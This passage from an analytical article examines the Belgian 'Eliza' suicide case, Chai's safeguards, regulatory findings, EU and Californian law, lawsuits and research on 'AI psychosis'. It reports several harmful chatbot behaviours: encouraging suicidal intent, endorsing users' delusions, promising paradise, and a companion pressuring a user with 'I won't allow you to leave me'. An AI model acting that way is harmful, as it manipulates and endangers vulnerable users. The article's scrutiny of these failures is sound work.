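Chai also kept training for engagement. According to its timeline, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to make its main model less likely to write replies that ended a chat. This changed the model itself, not just which of its drafts was chosen. In December 2025 Chai introduced much larger models and reported that both revenue and screen time had risen by 25%.

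### Scrutiny since 2023

Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, created a companion on the app and told it he was tired of living. He wrote in September 2024 that it had encouraged suicidal intent. This was one man's test and has the same limits as the newsroom tests, but he published it almost eighteen months after Chai added the crisis message. Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai in July 2024, after Dewitte's complaint.

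In April 2025, US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Chai and two competitors, asking them to describe their safeguards and how they trained their models. In August, 44 state attorneys general sent a letter to Chai and ten other AI companies, warning that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children.

On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices requiring Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, reported that Chai had not directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages.

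This finding is surprising because Chai had announced a feature for exactly that purpose in March 2023. It also conflicts with Chai's own answers, summarised in the same document. The company said that when its classifiers detected an intention to self-harm, a separate model took over and offered "resources and de-escalation". It also said it was still rolling out a system for refusing and redirecting such messages, which could explain the discrepancy if the system was incomplete during those three months. But that would not explain the absence of the old crisis message, which Chai may have removed or which may have appeared too unreliably to mention. eSafety did no technical testing of its own, so its findings do not establish which account is right.

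Chai also told the regulator that 22% of the models behind its service had no tools for detecting self-harm in users' messages. The percentages in the findings fit a total of nine models, which would mean two lacked these tools, although Chai advertises hundreds of its own models. It is unclear how many conversations used the models without them. When the regulator asked how often its safety tools made mistakes, Chai described the error rates only as high, medium or low.

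Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it, compared with 37 at Character.AI. That is a lot for such a small company, but not for an app that, according to Chai, had passed a million daily users by January 2025. Over the three months, Chai confirmed only 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide. With that many users, it is more likely that people often have such conversations but rarely report them, so a review system that relies on user reports will miss most of them.

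Chai told the regulator that it deliberately avoided sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative, because it did not suit fiction. It preferred to classify what the user was trying to do. This is reasonable, since people write sad scenes without being in danger. But a classifier designed not to flag fiction might also miss someone like Pierre, whose offer to sacrifice himself so that an artificial intelligence could save the planet sounds like something a character in a story would say.

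The regulator was mainly concerned with children and found that Chai had taken no action against users below its minimum age. Chai has offered no free access in Australia since 8 March 2026. A paywall or an age check might not have kept out an adult like Pierre.

### Chai's current safeguards

Chai's *Safety Center*, an undated page that describes the company's current policy, says the app is only for adults and that an outside firm can check ages from a selfie or an identity document. The system scans every message from a user for self-harm content. If it finds any, it refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. Users who say they intend to harm themselves get a notification about crisis services.

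In principle, this fixes the main weakness of the 2023 message, because it changes the bot's reply as well as adding a notice. But the scan depends on what the user writes, and in the last exchange La Libre printed, the bot brought up Pierre's wish to die. Chai says its models are designed to refuse to produce self-harm content, which should cover that case if they detect the danger in affectionate or religious language. Checking messages one at a time could also miss a belief that grows over weeks as the bot agrees with the user.

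In a July 2026 press release, Chai (2026) said it had around 15 staff and more than $100 million in annual revenue. Beauchamp called the latest version of the app, then under review for Apple's App Store, the safest the company had released. He said the team had worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to finish "an entirely new AI governance system" that gave staff more oversight. He also said they had tried to get past the existing safeguards themselves before each round of changes. The release is written as an interview, but Chai issued it, and it contains no test results. Chai could help show how well the crisis notification works by using its logs to report how often it appears and what the bot writes just before and after it.

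## How the case has been used in debates on companion chatbots and "AI psychosis"

### What the AI Act would require of Eliza

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Pierre talked to Eliza, so it does not apply to his death. But Belgian politicians and academics used the case to argue for a stricter Act, and readers can check the adopted version against what happened to him.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026). Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. That duty took effect on 2 August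 2026 and applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, according to law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Slovenian regulator AKOS's web page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that chatbot companies got no extra time to tell users they are talking to AI.

The Act does not automatically class companion chatbots as "unacceptable" or "high risk", the two categories De Ketelaere had proposed to Lovens, so the disclosure duty is the main rule that clearly covers them. That duty would have made no difference to Pierre, who already knew that Eliza was a chatbot.

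### Can the ban reach harm that builds up over weeks?

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the ban would have helped either. Krook argues that it would be hard to show that the manipulation was purposeful, because Chai wanted to create a friendly, engaging product and gained nothing from a user's death. It would also be hard to show that the chatbot caused Pierre's death, because he was already in despair. The length of the conversations would not be an obstacle, because under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, significant harm can accumulate over time.

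Purpose is probably less of an obstacle than Krook suggests. The adopted text covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to, and the recitals do not require a company to have intended the harm. Krook accepts that companies could reasonably foresee similar harm now that the case is public. A regulator could also point to Chai's own papers, which describe how it selected replies to keep people talking. The regulator would still have to argue that this was manipulation and not just an attempt to make an entertaining product.

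Causation is much harder to establish. Krook notes that nobody brought a criminal or negligence case over Pierre's death, which could mean that the evidence was lacking. The absence of a case is only weak evidence of that, since a widow with two small children may have many reasons to stay out of court. Still, the published excerpts are too few and too poorly dated to show that Pierre would have lived without the chatbot. Krook also suggests that religious talk may have primed Pierre to think about self-harm, writing that the subject came up only after Eliza turned to heaven and the afterlife, but La Libre did not publish enough of the conversation to establish that order.

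Krook also argues that telling people they are talking to AI may make them trust it more. In an experiment funded by Meta, people trusted an application more when it was labelled as using AI. But other studies cited in the same paper found that people relied less on advice they knew came from an algorithm. We can't infer much from these findings about someone who has confided in a companion for six weeks. The mixed evidence is a reason to expect little from labels, but not to think they do harm.

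One remedy Krook considers is to class therapeutic chatbots as high-risk. This classification might well not have covered Eliza, because Chai did not market its app as a mental health product. EU rules on medical devices have the same gap, since they depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for.

Consumer law looks more promising. It bans commercial practices that distort consumers' decisions, which under the European Commission's guidance can include getting people to spend more time on a service than they meant to. Krook cites a researcher whose Replika companion told her "I won't allow you to leave me" when she tried to delete the app. A regulator could use these rules against a chatbot that pressures users to stay, without proving that it contributed to a death. The rules would address the hours Pierre spent on the app, though not directly what Eliza told him about his family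 or paradise.

### The comparison with Molly Russell

Krook uses the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in 2017, to show that accumulated content can contribute to a death. In 2022 a coroner in England concluded that depression and the harmful effects of what she had seen online both contributed to her fatal self-harm. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended material about depression and self-harm to her, some of which she had not asked for. Krook, citing another paper, gives a total of more than 20,000 images and videos. No single post need have been decisive, and Krook argues that Eliza's messages could similarly have contributed to Pierre's death together, even if none would have done so alone.

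That part of the comparison is sound. Pierre's case is stronger in one respect, because Chai's own model wrote Eliza's messages to Pierre, while other people had made the posts Russell saw. But Krook goes too far in calling the inquest a precedent. An English coroner may not decide who is legally liable, and the conclusion binds no court in the EU. The coroner also applied an easier test, finding that online material had contributed more than minimally to Russell's death, whereas Article 5 requires manipulation that leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

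The inquest also had far better evidence. It examined records of what Russell had seen, and representatives of Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions about that material. To reach a similar finding, a Belgian court would need the full logs of Pierre's conversations and someone from Chai to explain them.

### California's law and the American lawsuits

California's legislators took the simpler approach of requiring companies to take precautions in advance. Their companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars companies from offering a companion chatbot in the state without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Companies must publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed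 by a company's violation of the law can sue.

Some of the law's rules protect only minors, but the suicide protocol also covers adults like Pierre. It addresses the failure De Ketelaere found in the logs, where the conversation continued after the word suicide came up. The law also requires more than Chai's crisis message of March 2023, which left the chatbot's reply unchanged. It would do less about the promise of paradise, which a company with a protocol could still fail to recognise as dangerous. The annual reports will give the public some figures, but the count of referrals will leave out conversations in which a chatbot should have made one and did not.

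Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced the bill, campaigned for it with Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in Florida in 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. It is unclear whether the Belgian case influenced the law.

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and her complaint reproduced many of the messages between her son and the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, which quoted months of his conversations with ChatGPT, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it.

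These filings put far more of the conversations on record than La Libre did. The families' lawyers chose what to quote, just as La Libre's journalists did, but a company can respond with the parts they left out, and a court can order both sides to hand over their records. As OpenAI's reply shows, the count of 1,275 chatbot messages mentioning suicide means little until someone separates those that encourage it from those that urge the user to call for help. No such exchange has taken place over Pierre's conversations. The Setzer evidence did not go before a jury either, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

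### Where "AI psychosis" comes from

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial in August 2023, five months after La Libre's report, that chatbots could fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard thought the cause could be the tension between feeling that one is talking to a real person and knowing that one isn't. The editorial's examples were invented, not drawn from patients, and included someone who stays up all night with a chatbot and believes they have found a way to save the planet. Østergaard published another editorial on the subject in 2025, subtitled "from guesswork to emerging cases".

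That year journalists and social media users began to talk about "AI psychosis", generally meaning that a chatbot had confirmed, elaborated or helped create someone's false beliefs. The phrase is not a diagnosis, and it is somewhat misleading because psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking, whereas most reported cases centre on delusions. It also covers both people who become delusional for the first time while using a chatbot and people whose existing illness gets worse, although the chatbot's role may be quite different in each.

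### Was Pierre delusional?

The DSM, American psychiatry's standard manual, describes a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that others in the same culture do not usually share. Several details in La Libre's report suggest that Pierre had such beliefs. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity, which makes sense only if he thought the chatbot could do that. He took a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza. He also seems to have expected to join Eliza after death.

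Some of this has other explanations. Fear about the climate is not a delusion, and many religious people look for signs in the Bible and believe in paradise, though that does not explain expecting to meet a chatbot there. Claire's account suggests that Pierre had already placed his hopes in AI before he found the app, as other people have, although La Libre wrote that he had become convinced through Eliza that AI would save the planet.

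It is also unclear how firmly Pierre believed any of it. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, but La Libre's report doesn't mention anyone challenging his beliefs about Eliza. He may have been certain, half convinced, or partly caught up in a story he was creating with the chatbot. His offer to sacrifice himself makes the last possibility less likely but does not rule it out.

A psychiatrist would have needed to question him to establish whether he had psychosis. The emergency doctor had seen him long before the conversations with Eliza. The psychiatrist he occasionally consulted has published no assessment, and Verheyden's newsroom got no answer to its question about psychosis. Even if he had psychosis, it could have come from severe depression, bipolar disorder or another illness, and we could not tell which from the label "AI psychosis".

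### How researchers have classified the case

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues drew on press accounts for a 2025 paper about chatbots and delusions. They described three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the AI is conscious or godlike, and a romantic attachment to the chatbot. Pierre's story has elements of all three, but journalists are more likely to report strange and dramatic cases, so the pattern may partly reflect what makes the news.

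In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) classified the case more firmly, as psychosis. They collected 18 reported cases of harm, three for each of six conditions, and had GPT-5 summarise what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. The summary of Pierre's case describes a "progression from anxiety to psychotic self-sacrificial ideation". GPT-5 then turned each case into five new scenarios for each of 24 demographic groups, which produced 120 invented users based on Pierre's case.

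The researchers had four language models reply to all of these users, and a smaller OpenAI model judged whether each reply made the situation better or worse. Excluding neutral replies, 49.6% of the replies to psychosis scenarios made things worse. The worst model was Euryale, which was tuned from an open model and is often used for companionship and role-play. In the psychosis scenarios, 61.4% of its replies made things worse.

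Those results are worrying whether or not Pierre was psychotic, because the test concerned how models respond to people who are. It was less suited to studying how a delusion develops. GPT-5 had written all the users' messages in advance, so the chatbot's agreement could not make a simulated user more convinced. The judging model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation. The test could easily have missed a gradual build-up like the one Krook worries about.

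*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026), a philosophy paper, lists ten attitudes that might lie behind a statement that a chatbot is conscious. They range from pretence for commercial gain, through make-believe and ordinary belief, to "bizarre delusion", and Peters puts Pierre in that last category. Peters argues that because Pierre offered Eliza a bargain, he must have thought it could understand the offer, make a promise and keep it. Peters finds this hard to explain unless Pierre at least implicitly believed that the chatbot was conscious.

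The inference is plausible but uncertain. Pierre might have thought that a powerful AI could manage the planet without thinking that it had feelings or experiences. Or he may have believed that God was communicating with him through the chatbot, as the Bible verse suggests. Peters's list also includes make-believe and "in-between" belief, where a person sincerely says something but does not consistently think or act as if it were true. Telling these apart from a delusion would require knowing how Pierre responded when someone challenged him. Peters hedges the conclusion and acknowledges that clinicians have documented few such cases systematically.

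Both papers also have weak sourcing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite only Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023), and the one press report Peters cites appears to be the same article. Euronews wrote that Pierre came to see Eliza as a sentient being and could no longer tell AI and human interactions apart. La Libre, whose journalists had read the logs, wrote only that he increasingly personified the chatbot. The detail that makes Pierre sound most delusional therefore comes from an article that retold La Libre's story. The simulation study also introduced a small error by saying that "psychiatrists" held the chatbot partly responsible, when La Libre had mentioned only one.

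The two papers may still be right about the man, but they are not independent evidence for a diagnosis because both rely mostly on Euronews.

### What larger studies add

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. People who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health sent 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners and others sent 90. Two clinicians read each report and recorded whether it described delusions, and a third clinician settled any disagreements.

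Of the 185 reports, 102 (55%) clearly described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious, while 18 had religious themes. More than half of all 185 reports mentioned social isolation, and four described a death by suicide. These findings make Pierre's case look less exceptional than it did in 2023. People also reported serious harm without clear signs of delusion, so the chatbot could have harmed Pierre even if he was not psychotic.

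The study cannot show how common such harm is, because only people who already blamed a chatbot had reason to fill in the form. Nobody verified their accounts or checked them against medical records. The form for relatives may have influenced some answers, since it included a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious and listed psychosis and delusions as harms to tick. Most of the reports involved ChatGPT, and most of those that dated the start of the harm put it in mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about Chai's much weaker model of early 2023.

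The clinicians' disagreements are especially relevant to Pierre. Before the third reader stepped in, the pairs agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of reports on which the two readers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Morrin and colleagues report a value of 0.52, which implies that the readers would have agreed on about 39% of the reports by chance. If clinicians often disagree when they read accounts from the people involved, a classification of Pierre based on a news article deserves even less confidence.

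Medical records avoid some of these problems because they cover patients under professional care, not just people who come forward to report harm. Olsen, Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots, and reported 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The search could find only cases that a clinician had written down, so 38 is probably an undercount. The study also doesn't establish whether heavier chatbot use was a cause of the illness or a symptom of it, which is unclear in Pierre's case too.

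The most useful comparison with Pierre may be a 26-year-old woman whose case psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described in 2025. She had no history of psychosis but came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The psychiatrists had examined her, treated her and read her chat logs. They also knew that she had slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which could have contributed. They still could not say for certain how much of her illness was due to the chatbot.
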